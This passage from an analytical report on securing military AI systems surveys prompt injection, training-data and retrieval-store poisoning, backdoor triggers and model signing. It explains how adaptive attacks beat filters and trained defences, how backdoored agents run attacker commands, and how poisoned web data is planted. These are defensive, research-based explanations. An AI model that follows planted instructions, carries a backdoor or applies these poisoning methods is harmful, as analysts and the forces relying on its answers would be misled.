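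A wrong answer can also be hard to spot when nothing in it looks like an attack. In one *SecPO* test (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), planted text asked a model diagnosing a patient to give a wrong but medically plausible diagnosis. A model with earlier training to resist planted instructions answered with inflammation of the rectum when the patient had haemorrhoids.

Omitted warnings are probably the worst of these harms. Suppose engineers report in a survey that a bridge carries 70 tonnes but has a cracked pier, and an attacker has planted an instruction elsewhere in the document store to leave out maintenance matters. Every statement in the model's answer could be true, and the analyst would learn about the crack only by reading the survey.

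In a false citation, the model repeats the enemy's load limit and attributes it to the engineers. Links to sources help if people open them. Software can also check that a quoted passage occurs in the cited document, which would catch an invented quotation but not an omission.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested defences against fixed lists of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence first. Nasr and colleagues therefore used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences, some designed to stop jailbreaks and others injection. An automated attacker repeatedly tried several wordings, scored the results and revised the best ones. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences by hand. The original papers had reported attack success near zero for most of the twelve defences, but adaptive attacks raised it above 90% for most of them.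 On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

Later work also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones, but by a smaller margin. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the adaptive ones 41.8%.

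These percentages depend partly on how many tries the attacker gets. An adaptive attacker may get hundreds of tries at each test case, and the case counts as lost if any try succeeds. A defence that loses 13% of cases after 800 tries each can therefore be stronger than one that loses 5% after a single try. Most tests also use an attack goal that is easy to check, such as making the model call a particular tool or add a word to its answer. Researchers know much less about how often planted text makes a model leave something out.

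### Input filters

A filter is a second model, usually a small one, that reads each document before the main model does and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Developers typically train it on both harmless text and known attacks. A filter is easy to install because it needs no change to the main model.

Nasr and colleagues got past three filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) in more than 90% of cases, and past a fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. They let the attacker see the filter's confidence score after every try. An enemy outside an air gap would not see the deployed filter's scores, but could often get a copy of the same filter and practise on it.

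Filters look for wording typical of an attack, so they can miss attacks written in ordinary language. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, the clause claimed that the reader's email assistant already had authority to reply. Two versions of PromptGuard could hardly tell the emails apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was hard because a filter that sees only the email cannot know what the user authorised, but an analyst's filter would have the same limitation.

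Nasr and colleagues found that filters raised more false alarms than the other defences. The problem could well be worse in military work. An analyst reading a captured order is looking for instructions such as "All vehicles will cross by the north bridge", and a filter strict enough to remove every command would remove those too.

Some newer filters cut out the suspicious passage and keep the rest. The one in *MINE* (2026) drops passages with little bearing on the user's question. Its developers attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, using Llama-3.1-70B as the main model. On their standard set of documents, the attack succeeded in 4.8% of cases and the model answered 85% of the questions correctly. On a set of longer documents, the attack succeeded in 23% of cases and accuracy was 65%. Intelligence reports tend to be long. A false load limit would also pass through such a filter,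 because it bears directly on the question.

### Marking untrusted text

A defence that uses fewer resources is to change how the application presents the documents, without altering the documents themselves. With spotlighting, the application uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model which to follow. With prompt sandwiching, it repeats the user's question after the documents, so that the question comes last in the prompt. Both methods add only some extra tokens and have little effect on ordinary answers.

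A fixed list of attacks had success rates as low as 1% against two defenses, marking outside text and repeating the user's task. When Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt, the success rate was above 95% against both. The successful texts often presented the hostile step as something the model had to do before it could finish the user's task, so repeating the task did not help. The weakness of marking is consistent with the findings on style and labels, since markers are also labels and the model gives labels too little weight. An office should probably still mark outside text, because doing so takes little effort and stops crude attacks, but it should not treat marking as a reason to let more outside documents in.

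### Training a model to resist

Developers can also train the model itself to ignore instructions in documents. StruQ, an early method, gives documents their own message type and trains the model on examples with simulated attacks in that part of the input. Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ in every case they tried.

SecAlign adds a comparison between two answers to each simulated attack, a good one that responds to the user and a bad one that follows the planted text. Training makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. Meta-SecAlign, its successor for open models, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones on AgentDojo, a standard test for agents.

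Chen and colleagues, whose first author also developed SecAlign, trace this failure to two causes. SecAlign's simulated attacks were weak, and its training formula kept the model close to the original, undefended one. In simplified form, training tries to increase

log [π(good | attacked) / π₀(good | attacked)] − log [π(bad | attacked) / π₀(bad | attacked)].

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is that probability for the original model, and "attacked" means that the document contains planted text. The original model often follows planted text, so its answers to attacked documents are a poor baseline. SecPO, the new method, uses the original model's answers to the document without planted text as the baseline, replacing π₀(good | attacked) and π₀(bad | attacked) with π₀(good | clean) and π₀(bad | clean). Training therefore puts the most weight on examples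 where planted text changes the original model's answer.

SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each example, an attacking model proposes eight wordings and a judging model scores them. This repeats for 30 rounds, for 240 tries in total. The process took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips for a model with 8 billion weights. The team reused the saved attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B, which took 7 hours on 8 chips.

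The table gives attack success on Qwen3.6-27B. SEP tests whether the model can do a task on a piece of text while ignoring an unrelated instruction in it. Genetic, TAP and PISmith are adaptive attacks that the team kept out of training.

| Test | Tries per case | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks | 6 | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| SEP, Genetic | 800 | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
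| SEP, TAP | 800 | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| SEP, PISmith | 10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, Genetic | 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

Chen and colleagues summarise the improvement on SEP as 13.3% for SecPO against 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. These are each model's worst results, and they come from different attacks (Genetic with 800 tries for SecPO, PISmith with 10 for Meta-SecAlign). On the same attack, the figures are 13.3% and 93.7%, so the conclusion hardly changes. Under the fixed attacks, however, the two defences look about equally good.

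The PISmith row may be the most relevant to an air-gapped network. PISmith trains an attacking model against a copy of the target, then tries ten attacks on each new document without learning from the results. This worked 94% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. An enemy who can practise on a copy of the model, but can't see what planted text does inside the network, is in much the same position.

SecPO training barely changed the model's usefulness on ordinary tasks. Its average score over six benchmarks was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after. On AgentDyn, where the agent has to change its plans according to what it reads, the model completed 71.7% of tasks both with and without SecPO, and 76.7% with Meta-SecAlign. By contrast, *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduced the test, reports that every defence added to the older GPT-4o sharply reduced the share of tasks the model completed.

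SecPO has the best published results of these training methods, but it needs an independent test, because Meta-SecAlign also looked good until other people attacked it. Unlike most defences at publication, SecPO has been tested against the kind of attack that broke its predecessor. The team tested it mainly with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, and assumed that the application always knows which text is untrusted. The forwarded email breaks that assumption. The attacks that succeeded often looked like a necessary step in the user's task.

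Training a model to resist planted instructions can also make it less likely to report them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two models to summarise emails and raise an alert about anything suspicious. Neither model carried out the planted instructions, but the ordinary Llama model flagged 89.8% of the attacks, while the version with SecAlign training flagged only 54.6%. An intelligence analyst would want to know that the enemy is planting instructions in local newspapers. SecPO may well have the same effect as SecAlign, because it trains the model to produce the answer to a clean document, and that answer contains no alert.

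DoD can apply such training only to models whose weights it holds. For proprietary models, it must rely on the company's training and outside tests. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind attacked seven models with a swarm of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 tries at each of 100 cases. The researchers switched off the separate filters around Google's models. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted every attack in 87 cases over the first 150 tries and in 66 cases over all 320. Three open models from Chinese companies each resisted every attack in between 1 and 5 cases over 150 tries.

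The swarm results also suggest that a model becomes less secure if it stays the same while attackers improve. Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 73 of 100 cases when the attacking agents ran on that same model, but in only 34 when they ran on the newer Gemini 4 Argon. Isolated networks receive updates late, so the model in the brigade's truck may be a year old while the enemy attacks with a newer one.

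A more drastic method is to train a model for one task only, so that it never learns to follow instructions in general. Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested three such small summarising models. Attacks on them succeeded between 10% and 25% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-3.5, which had learned to follow instructions before it received the same training in summarising. The small models wrote much poorer summaries, though, and the best summariser of the three was also the easiest to hijack. These are old models, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

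### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The remaining approach assumes that planted text will sometimes fool the model and limits the resulting harm. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, proposed using two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and decides what to do, but never reads outside documents. A quarantined model reads the documents but has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them while hiding the contents from the privileged model, which can still issue instructions such as "put the result of step 2 in the report."

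CaMeL, from a team including Google DeepMind researchers, extends this idea. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before the system reads any outside data, so planted text can change a value but can't add a step to the program. A special interpreter runs the program, tags every value with its source and who may see it, and checks the tags before each tool call.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Developers have to rebuild an agent around CaMeL, and adapting it to new kinds of work is hard. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left it out of one comparison because the shared test set-up could not faithfully reproduce its interpreter and policies.

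The AgentDojo attacks were fixed, so CaMeL's score comes from the same sort of test that made the filters look better than they were. There is reason to expect CaMeL to hold up better against adaptive attacks, because an attacker has to defeat ordinary program logic as well as a model. Narisetty and colleagues found some support for this with Progent, another defence, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But they used one small model and one handwritten attack, and their company sells security tools built on this approach. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed from 45% to 27%.

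CaMeL has a larger gap for an analyst who only reads. Its developers state that they do not try to prevent misleading text. If a program summarises an article that contains a hostile sentence, the summary may be slanted, and the interpreter has no tool call to check.

A similar design could still help with the bridge question. The program might have the quarantined model read each document separately and return only a bridge's name, its load limit and any warnings. Ordinary software would then put the results in a table and add the name of each source. A false load limit in the newspaper could still reach the table, but it would be listed under the newspaper's name, not the engineers'. Nothing in the newspaper could make the model leave out the cracked pier in the engineers' survey, because the model would read the survey separately. The design only works when the answer fits a fixed set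 of fields, so it could handle "Which bridges carry 60 tonnes?" but not "What is the enemy planning in the north?"

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can settle such cases. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Ignoring that statement would block honest requests, while accepting it would let the system pay dishonest ones. The system needs evidence about whether the approval exists, which the email doesn't contain. One could reply that an imperfect defence can still be worth having, and that a system can check approvals in a record the attacker can't write to. But an analyst often has no such record, because the enemy's documents are the only evidence available.

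### The arithmetic of volume

The sum worked out for the logistics assistant also applies to much better defences. If they let through only 1% of hostile documents and an enemy plants 500, the chance of at least one success, with independent attempts, is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

The attempts may well not be independent. If the enemy copies one text into 500 documents, the model will tend to respond to all of them in the same way. In the extreme case, the text works in every document or in none, so the chance of any success is back to 1%. The average number of successes is still five, but it now comes from a 1% chance of 500 successes, which would be a disaster for the staff.

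Real figures fall in between. In a test that Narisetty and colleagues quote, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent tries with equal odds would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten and 99% with a hundred. Some cases were evidently much harder than others and resisted even a hundred tries. An attacker can raise the success rate by learning from each failure or by making the 500 texts different from one another. A hostile document in the retrieval store has no effect until somebody asks a question that retrieves it.

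To keep the chance that any attack succeeds below 5% across 500 independent hostile documents, the defences would have to let through no more than about one attack in 10,000. Testers would need to run roughly 29,000 varied attacks without a success to show this with 95% confidence. The adaptive AgentDojo test of SecPO used 80 cases.

Reducing the number of hostile documents is easier. At the same 1% success rate, five hostile documents give a 4.9% chance that at least one attack will succeed. This is the best argument for the authorising official's condition that the logistics assistant take documents only from US and allied forces. An intelligence office can't accept that condition because it has to read enemy documents.

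## Poisoned training data and retrieval stores

The local newspaper's false load limit contains no instruction, but the lie still works if the model repeats it. Data poisoning means planting false or hostile material in the data that a model learns from or consults. An enemy can do this in three places.

A company first trains its model on public text, which anyone with a website can add to. DoD or a contractor may then train the model further on military examples, a step called fine-tuning. An outsider can tamper with those examples only through an insider or through documents that the military collects. The retrieval store is probably the easiest target, since a planted passage takes effect as soon as somebody asks a question that retrieves it. It is also the easiest to clean, because an administrator can delete the passage, while nobody has a reliable way to delete something from the model's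 weights.

### How a trigger becomes tied to a behaviour

Training repeatedly makes slight adjustments to a model's weights to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token in a text. If a rare phrase comes before the same kind of text in every document that contains it, those documents all strengthen the association between the two. Other documents do little to weaken it because they don't contain the phrase. The model thus learns a backdoor, a rule that tests on ordinary questions never activate.

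In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, examined backdoored models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They found that some internal features detected the trigger, while others carried the signal forward and tracked the new language. Removing some features stopped the switch, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch. A defender who finds the features that detect a trigger may therefore still be unable to disable the backdoor.

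*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier attacks in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or fine-tuning itself, rather than a strange phrase. A model triggered by fine-tuning could pass every test on delivery and change its behavior only after DoD fine-tunes it on its own data.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would take about 155,000 poisoned documents of the length used in the study below. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) showed that far fewer can be enough. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion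 weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. They trained 72 models in total, counting repeats and variations.

Each poisoned document contained real text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means each token is on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones.

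With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, and a rise of 50 was enough to damage the text visibly. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but the attack needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the larger model's training tokens.

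The result is narrow because the attack produced gibberish, a nuisance that an analyst would notice at once, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. The team also tested these models before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In another model, a language-switching backdoor slowly weakened as the team continued training on clean text. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and argues that getting documents into a training set is harder for attackers than writing them.

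Getting poisoned data into a training set can be cheap. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written jointly with other US agencies and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes two methods. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired address on the list and change the content there. This can cost about $1,000, and for one dataset as little as $60. Wikipedia publishes copies at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before a copy is made. By one estimate, up to 6.5% of Wikipedia could be poisoned this way.

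### Whether a backdoor survives later training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is a follow-up by a team that includes some of the same researchers. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then put each model through three further stages of clean training to make it an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

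They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of punctuation, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on Anthropic's machines without the attacker's help. A military equivalent might be the name of a unit or operation. The table shows the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 tries produced the hostile command.

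| Weights in the model | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The most effective poisoned documents, which were also the hardest to spot, stated the rule in plain prose, for example as a note about a software fix. They gave the 92.7% result, while documents that demonstrated the rule in a sample conversation gave 3.2%. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

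But 0.1% of this training set is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each. That figure comes from a single training run. The two studies do not show that 250 web pages can take over a military agent.

It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. They were in Hu and colleagues' tests, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for a poison that had no trigger and used comments in public discussions to make a model prefer one name over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. This may be because later training contains plenty of text that bears on a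 general preference but almost none that contains a particular trigger.

### Poisoned military examples

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than the original training data, but the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference to the attack. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 (2%) made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

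Further clean training that taught the model to prefer harmless answers then switched that backdoor off. Hu and colleagues used the same public preference dataset in their own clean training, but it had almost no effect on their backdoor. This is probably because the dataset covers harmful requests, which the first backdoor concerned, but not typing commands. If so, clean training removes a backdoor only when it happens to cover the hidden behaviour, which the defender does not know.

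An insider could realistically plant ninety poisoned examples. A headquarters that trained its assistant on 20,000 old convoy requests would be trusting every clerk who had been able to edit them.

### What a buyer of finished weights can check

DoD usually receives a model as a file of weights, which does not list the documents the model was trained on. Developers often keep their training data secret. Even if they shared it, one person would need about 1,500 years of non-stop reading to read 260 billion tokens. NSA advises buyers to ask developers to certify that the data contained no "known compromised data", but a developer who had overlooked 250 poisoned documents could still sign that in good faith.

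The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, therefore funded research on detecting backdoors in finished models through a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main methods that came out of it. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but works less well as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful.

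In the programme's test on language models, the best four detectors separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly when the triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. Unreliable triggers still matter because an attacker who can show a model the trigger many times may accept a backdoor that works only occasionally. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, most detectors' performance dropped only slightly.

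Reese and colleagues also found that clean models pick up accidental weaknesses that resemble backdoors and cause false alarms. Their programme did not cover models with more than about 7 billion weights. They consider removing a backdoor completely to be an unsolved problem, so a buyer who finds a backdoor should probably discard the model.

The best-known newer tool is a scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. Its researchers noticed that backdoored models tend to repeat pieces of their poisoned data when given an almost empty prompt, attend to the trigger separately from the rest of the input, and often activate on only part of the trigger. The scanner collects what the model repeats, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by these signs.

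According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a backdoor scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a true false alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion weights.

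Microsoft warns that its scanner works less well on backdoors without a fixed output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. An enemy might likewise evade detection by using a topic, such as a particular river crossing, as the trigger.

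Two papers from November 2026 examine how to detect backdoors by reading a model's weights directly. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) never runs the model, and it named part of the trigger as its top candidate for all 14 ordinary backdoors. However, both models were tiny, and attackers who trained with a penalty designed to hide the trigger could push it off the top of the overall ranking. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) points out that, as far as its authors know, no clean model in earlier tests of such detectors had learned a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. Military models may have many such rules. If DoD trains a model to add a handling notice whenever a certain programme's name appears, a detector could easily mistake that for an attack.

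A backdoor may be easier to detect as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a controlled experiment in which probes like those of Ye and colleagues detected when a model was about to misbehave, with a score above 0.99 (0.5 is guessing). The probes did not require knowledge of the trigger. TrojAI's evaluators got 0.998 with such probes when the model had learned to respond immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. DoD can use this method only on models whose internals it can read.

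An authorising official has good reason to refuse a model if a scan finds a working trigger, but should give little weight to a scan that finds nothing, especially if the model is large.

### How a planted passage gets fetched and believed

A retrieval store chooses passages by similarity. A program called an encoder turns every passage into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same to the question and gives each passage a score:

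score = similarity(encoder(question), encoder(passage)).

The application passes the few highest-scoring passages to the model. The score reflects what a passage is about, not whether it is true. "The north bridge carries 40 tonnes" and "the north bridge carries 70 tonnes" would score almost the same.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to turn this into an attack. A planted passage must score high enough for the application to fetch it, and it must also lead the model to give the attacker's answer. These requirements can conflict, since a passage that merely repeats the question would score very well but wouldn't produce that answer. The paper therefore builds each passage from two parts, one for each requirement.

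In one experiment, researchers planted five passages per target question in a store of 2,681,468 clean ones, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the questions. The attacker could not see the store or query the encoder or the model. The attack does require knowing each question in advance, though an enemy can guess many of the questions a headquarters will ask, such as which bridges can carry a tank.

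*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when the planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer among the passages fetched. Newer attacks try to get around this limit. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes one that determined the answer even though honest passages outnumbered the planted one by four to one. It also got past several filters by spreading the hostile content across multiple harmless-looking passages.

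### A vote among five passages

An application can keep a single passage from dominating by having the model answer from each passage separately and then taking a vote among the answers. Suppose it fetches five passages about the north bridge, which carries 40 tonnes. Every planted passage gives the figure as 70, and all the others give the correct one. The vote returns 40 tonnes if one or two passages are planted, but 70 if three are.

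Some honest passages will mention the bridge without giving a load limit. The table assumes that each honest passage has a 60% chance of stating the limit and is otherwise not counted in the vote.

| Planted passages | False answer wins | Tie | True answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 15% | 82% |
| 2 | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If two passages are planted, for example, the other three are honest. The false answer wins if at most one of those three states the limit, which has a probability of 0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² ≈ 35%. So an attacker can often win with a minority of the passages. An application that reports a tie, or shows how the votes split, would at least warn the analyst in many of these cases.

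The vote is only as strong as the limit on how many passages one attacker can get retrieved. Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question, enough to fill every retrieval slot. A better rule gives each source one vote, however many passages it supplies, but three newspapers that reprint the same planted story would still count as three sources.

### Newer defences for retrieval

Some defences act on the search itself. On one encoder, the methods in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) cut an attack's success rate from 90% to 2% or less. *RAGuard* (2026) retrains the encoder on poisoned examples, which lowered attack success only from 10.1% to 7.2% when 10% of the store was poisoned. A second layer, which removes one influential passage from suspicious results, stopped every remaining attack in the test. The share of searches that found a useful passage fell from 31.9% to 31.4% with 10% of the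 store poisoned, but from 31.8% to 27.4% with 30% poisoned.

Other defences examine the passages after the search. *GuardRAG* (2026) limited a version of the PoisonedRAG attack to average success rates of 0.8%, 4.0% and 8.0% on three sets of questions, and discarded at most 10% of the honest passages. *RAGSentinel* (2026) and *PRA-RAG* (2026) check for agreement among passages with more refined methods than a vote, and each offers a mathematical guarantee under stated assumptions. *PRA-RAG* reduced attack success to as low as 1%. *RAGSentinel* reports that an older defence, CrAM, let through 38% to 57% of PoisonedRAG attacks.

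These results are good, but most come from tests against attacks published before the defence existed. Defences against planted instructions also looked good in such tests, until Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks. Methods based on agreement have another problem in intelligence work. They assume that most of the passages are honest, but most passages about the enemy's plans may come from the enemy.

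### The joint guidance on data security

*AI Data Security* is the main official advice on protecting the data itself. The agencies address it to owners of national security systems, among others, but it is not binding. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US civilian cyber security agency CISA says only that these owners are "encouraged" to review it.

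| Measure | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records: a signed log of each item's origin and changes, which users can add to but not rewrite | Someone quietly altering the history of the data | False material with an accurately recorded origin |
| Hashes: short fingerprints that change if the data changes | Tampering in storage or transit; a web page swapped after listing | Material that was already bad when someone took the fingerprint |
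| Digital signatures | Forgery or alteration by anyone without the signer's key | False statements by the signer; stolen keys |
| Trusted storage: certified devices and a signed database, checked before each training run | An intruder changing data after it arrives | Poison that arrived by the proper route |
| Checks for drift: comparing current inputs and outputs with earlier ones | Sudden changes going unnoticed | Slow poisoning; a backdoor that nobody has triggered |

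Provenance records are probably the most useful of these after an attack. If a newspaper turns out to be under enemy control, the staff can use the records to find and remove everything that came from it.

A valid digital signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this document, but it does not show that the document is true. The sender's software computes the document's hash and combines it with the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. If a patrol photographs an inflatable tank, believes it is real and signs the report, the signature will be valid even though the report is wrong. If the enemy captures a unit's radio along with its keys, false reports will also carry valid signatures until somebody cancels the keys. NSA likewise says that content credentials, which are signed records of where a picture or text came from, do not show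 whether the content is true.

NSA suggests that slow changes usually indicate drift, in which a model becomes outdated as the world changes, while abrupt changes more likely indicate an attack. This advice suits a business better than a military at war. Accurate reports can also change abruptly when an offensive begins, and an enemy could make its poisoning look like drift by changing the planted material a little each month.

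NSA suggests adding more clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, but this offers little protection against a backdoor. In fine-tuning tests that Souly and colleagues published five months later, a hundred times as much clean data barely weakened the attack. Adding clean data may still help against ordinary false statements, which compete with true ones on the same subject.

### Reports that are meant to deceive

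NSA also advises removing inaccurate information from training data as far as feasible. An intelligence office can't do this with its reporting, because it often can't tell which reports are false when they arrive, and a lie can be valuable evidence once somebody recognises it. For example, if the enemy keeps spreading stories that the north bridge is about to collapse, it may want the convoys to go south, and a filter that deleted the stories would remove that clue.

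The alternative is to keep every claim attached to its source. NATO armies have long graded reports on two scales, from A to F for the reliability of the source and from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. The scales are separate because a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. A retrieval store can keep these grades with each passage, but a similarity search ignores them unless developers build them into the ranking or the answer. If an analyst asks what the enemy is planning in the north, a useful answer might be that two intercepts and a newspaper, all of which the enemy could have staged, point to a withdrawal, while aerial photographs show new fuel dumps. An answer that simply predicted a withdrawal would present a claim the enemy may have planted as the model's own conclusion.

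Source grades can be manipulated as well. An enemy that controls a source can have it send true reports for months, until it earns a high grade, and then send a false one when it matters. Analysts faced this problem long before language models, but a model may make it worse by merging twenty reports into a fluent paragraph, so nobody notices that the central claim rests on only one of them.

All this is a strong reason to keep enemy material in the retrieval store and out of training. Fine-tuning separates a claim from its source and its grade, and nobody can cleanly remove the claim later. Sometimes an office has little choice but to train on enemy material, for instance if a model has to learn the slang in intercepted radio traffic. The office could then train a separate model that only translates, so that the answering model does not learn the false claims in the traffic. A backdoor in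 the translator could still change a message before any analyst saw it, so human linguists would need to check a sample of its translations against the originals.

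## Protecting model weights and the software supply chain

Nobody can yet prove that a model has no backdoor. It is much easier to prove that the file on the server is the one the developer released, which rules out tampering in transit. This check doesn't stop anyone from making a copy that would be useful to an enemy.

### From the company to the secret network

DoD has not published a detailed procedure for importing a model at IL6 or above. The table shows a typical route for software entering a classified network.

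| Step | What an enemy could swap or copy | What would catch or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Export: the company copies the weights out of its training system | An insider keeps a copy, or substitutes an altered version | Two people to approve each export; a log of copies |
| Signing | A thief with the signing key signs an altered version | Keys that never leave a secure device; a second confirmation of the fingerprint |
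| Scanning on the low side | Hostile code hidden in the file | A file format that cannot hold code; scanners |
| Transfer by guard or disk | Someone swaps or copies the disk | The signature exposes a swap; encryption makes a copy useless |
| Verification on the high side | A false public key arrives with a false model | A public key sent by a separate route |
| Loading | An administrator replaces the weights after the check | A new check at every load; remote attestation |

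The first step is the hardest for DoD to check. If an insider substitutes an altered model before the company signs it, the signature will be valid and every later check will pass.

### What a signature covers

To sign a model, the company first computes a hash of each file. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 32 bytes long even for a terabyte of weights, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

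*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open standard for signing models. The company supplying a model lists the hashes of all the model's files and signs the list. The recipient recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature. The standard works with an organisation's own keys, so an isolated network doesn't have to rely on an outside service.

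Companies have adopted model signing faster than their customers have started checking the signatures. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual task, which a busy administrator can skip.

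The signature also has to cover more than the weights. The attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) works when the publisher has signed the weights but not the templates, the small text files that control how the application lays out instructions and questions for the model. Signing every file in the release, and checking them all when the model runs, prevents the attack.

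The server often runs a different file from the one the developer signed. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each, and users compress them to about 4 bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine, such as one in a brigade's truck. The compressed file has a new hash, so the original signature no longer covers it. Anyone could try to check the file by repeating the compression and comparing hashes, but the hashes may not match because computers round numbers in slightly different ways.

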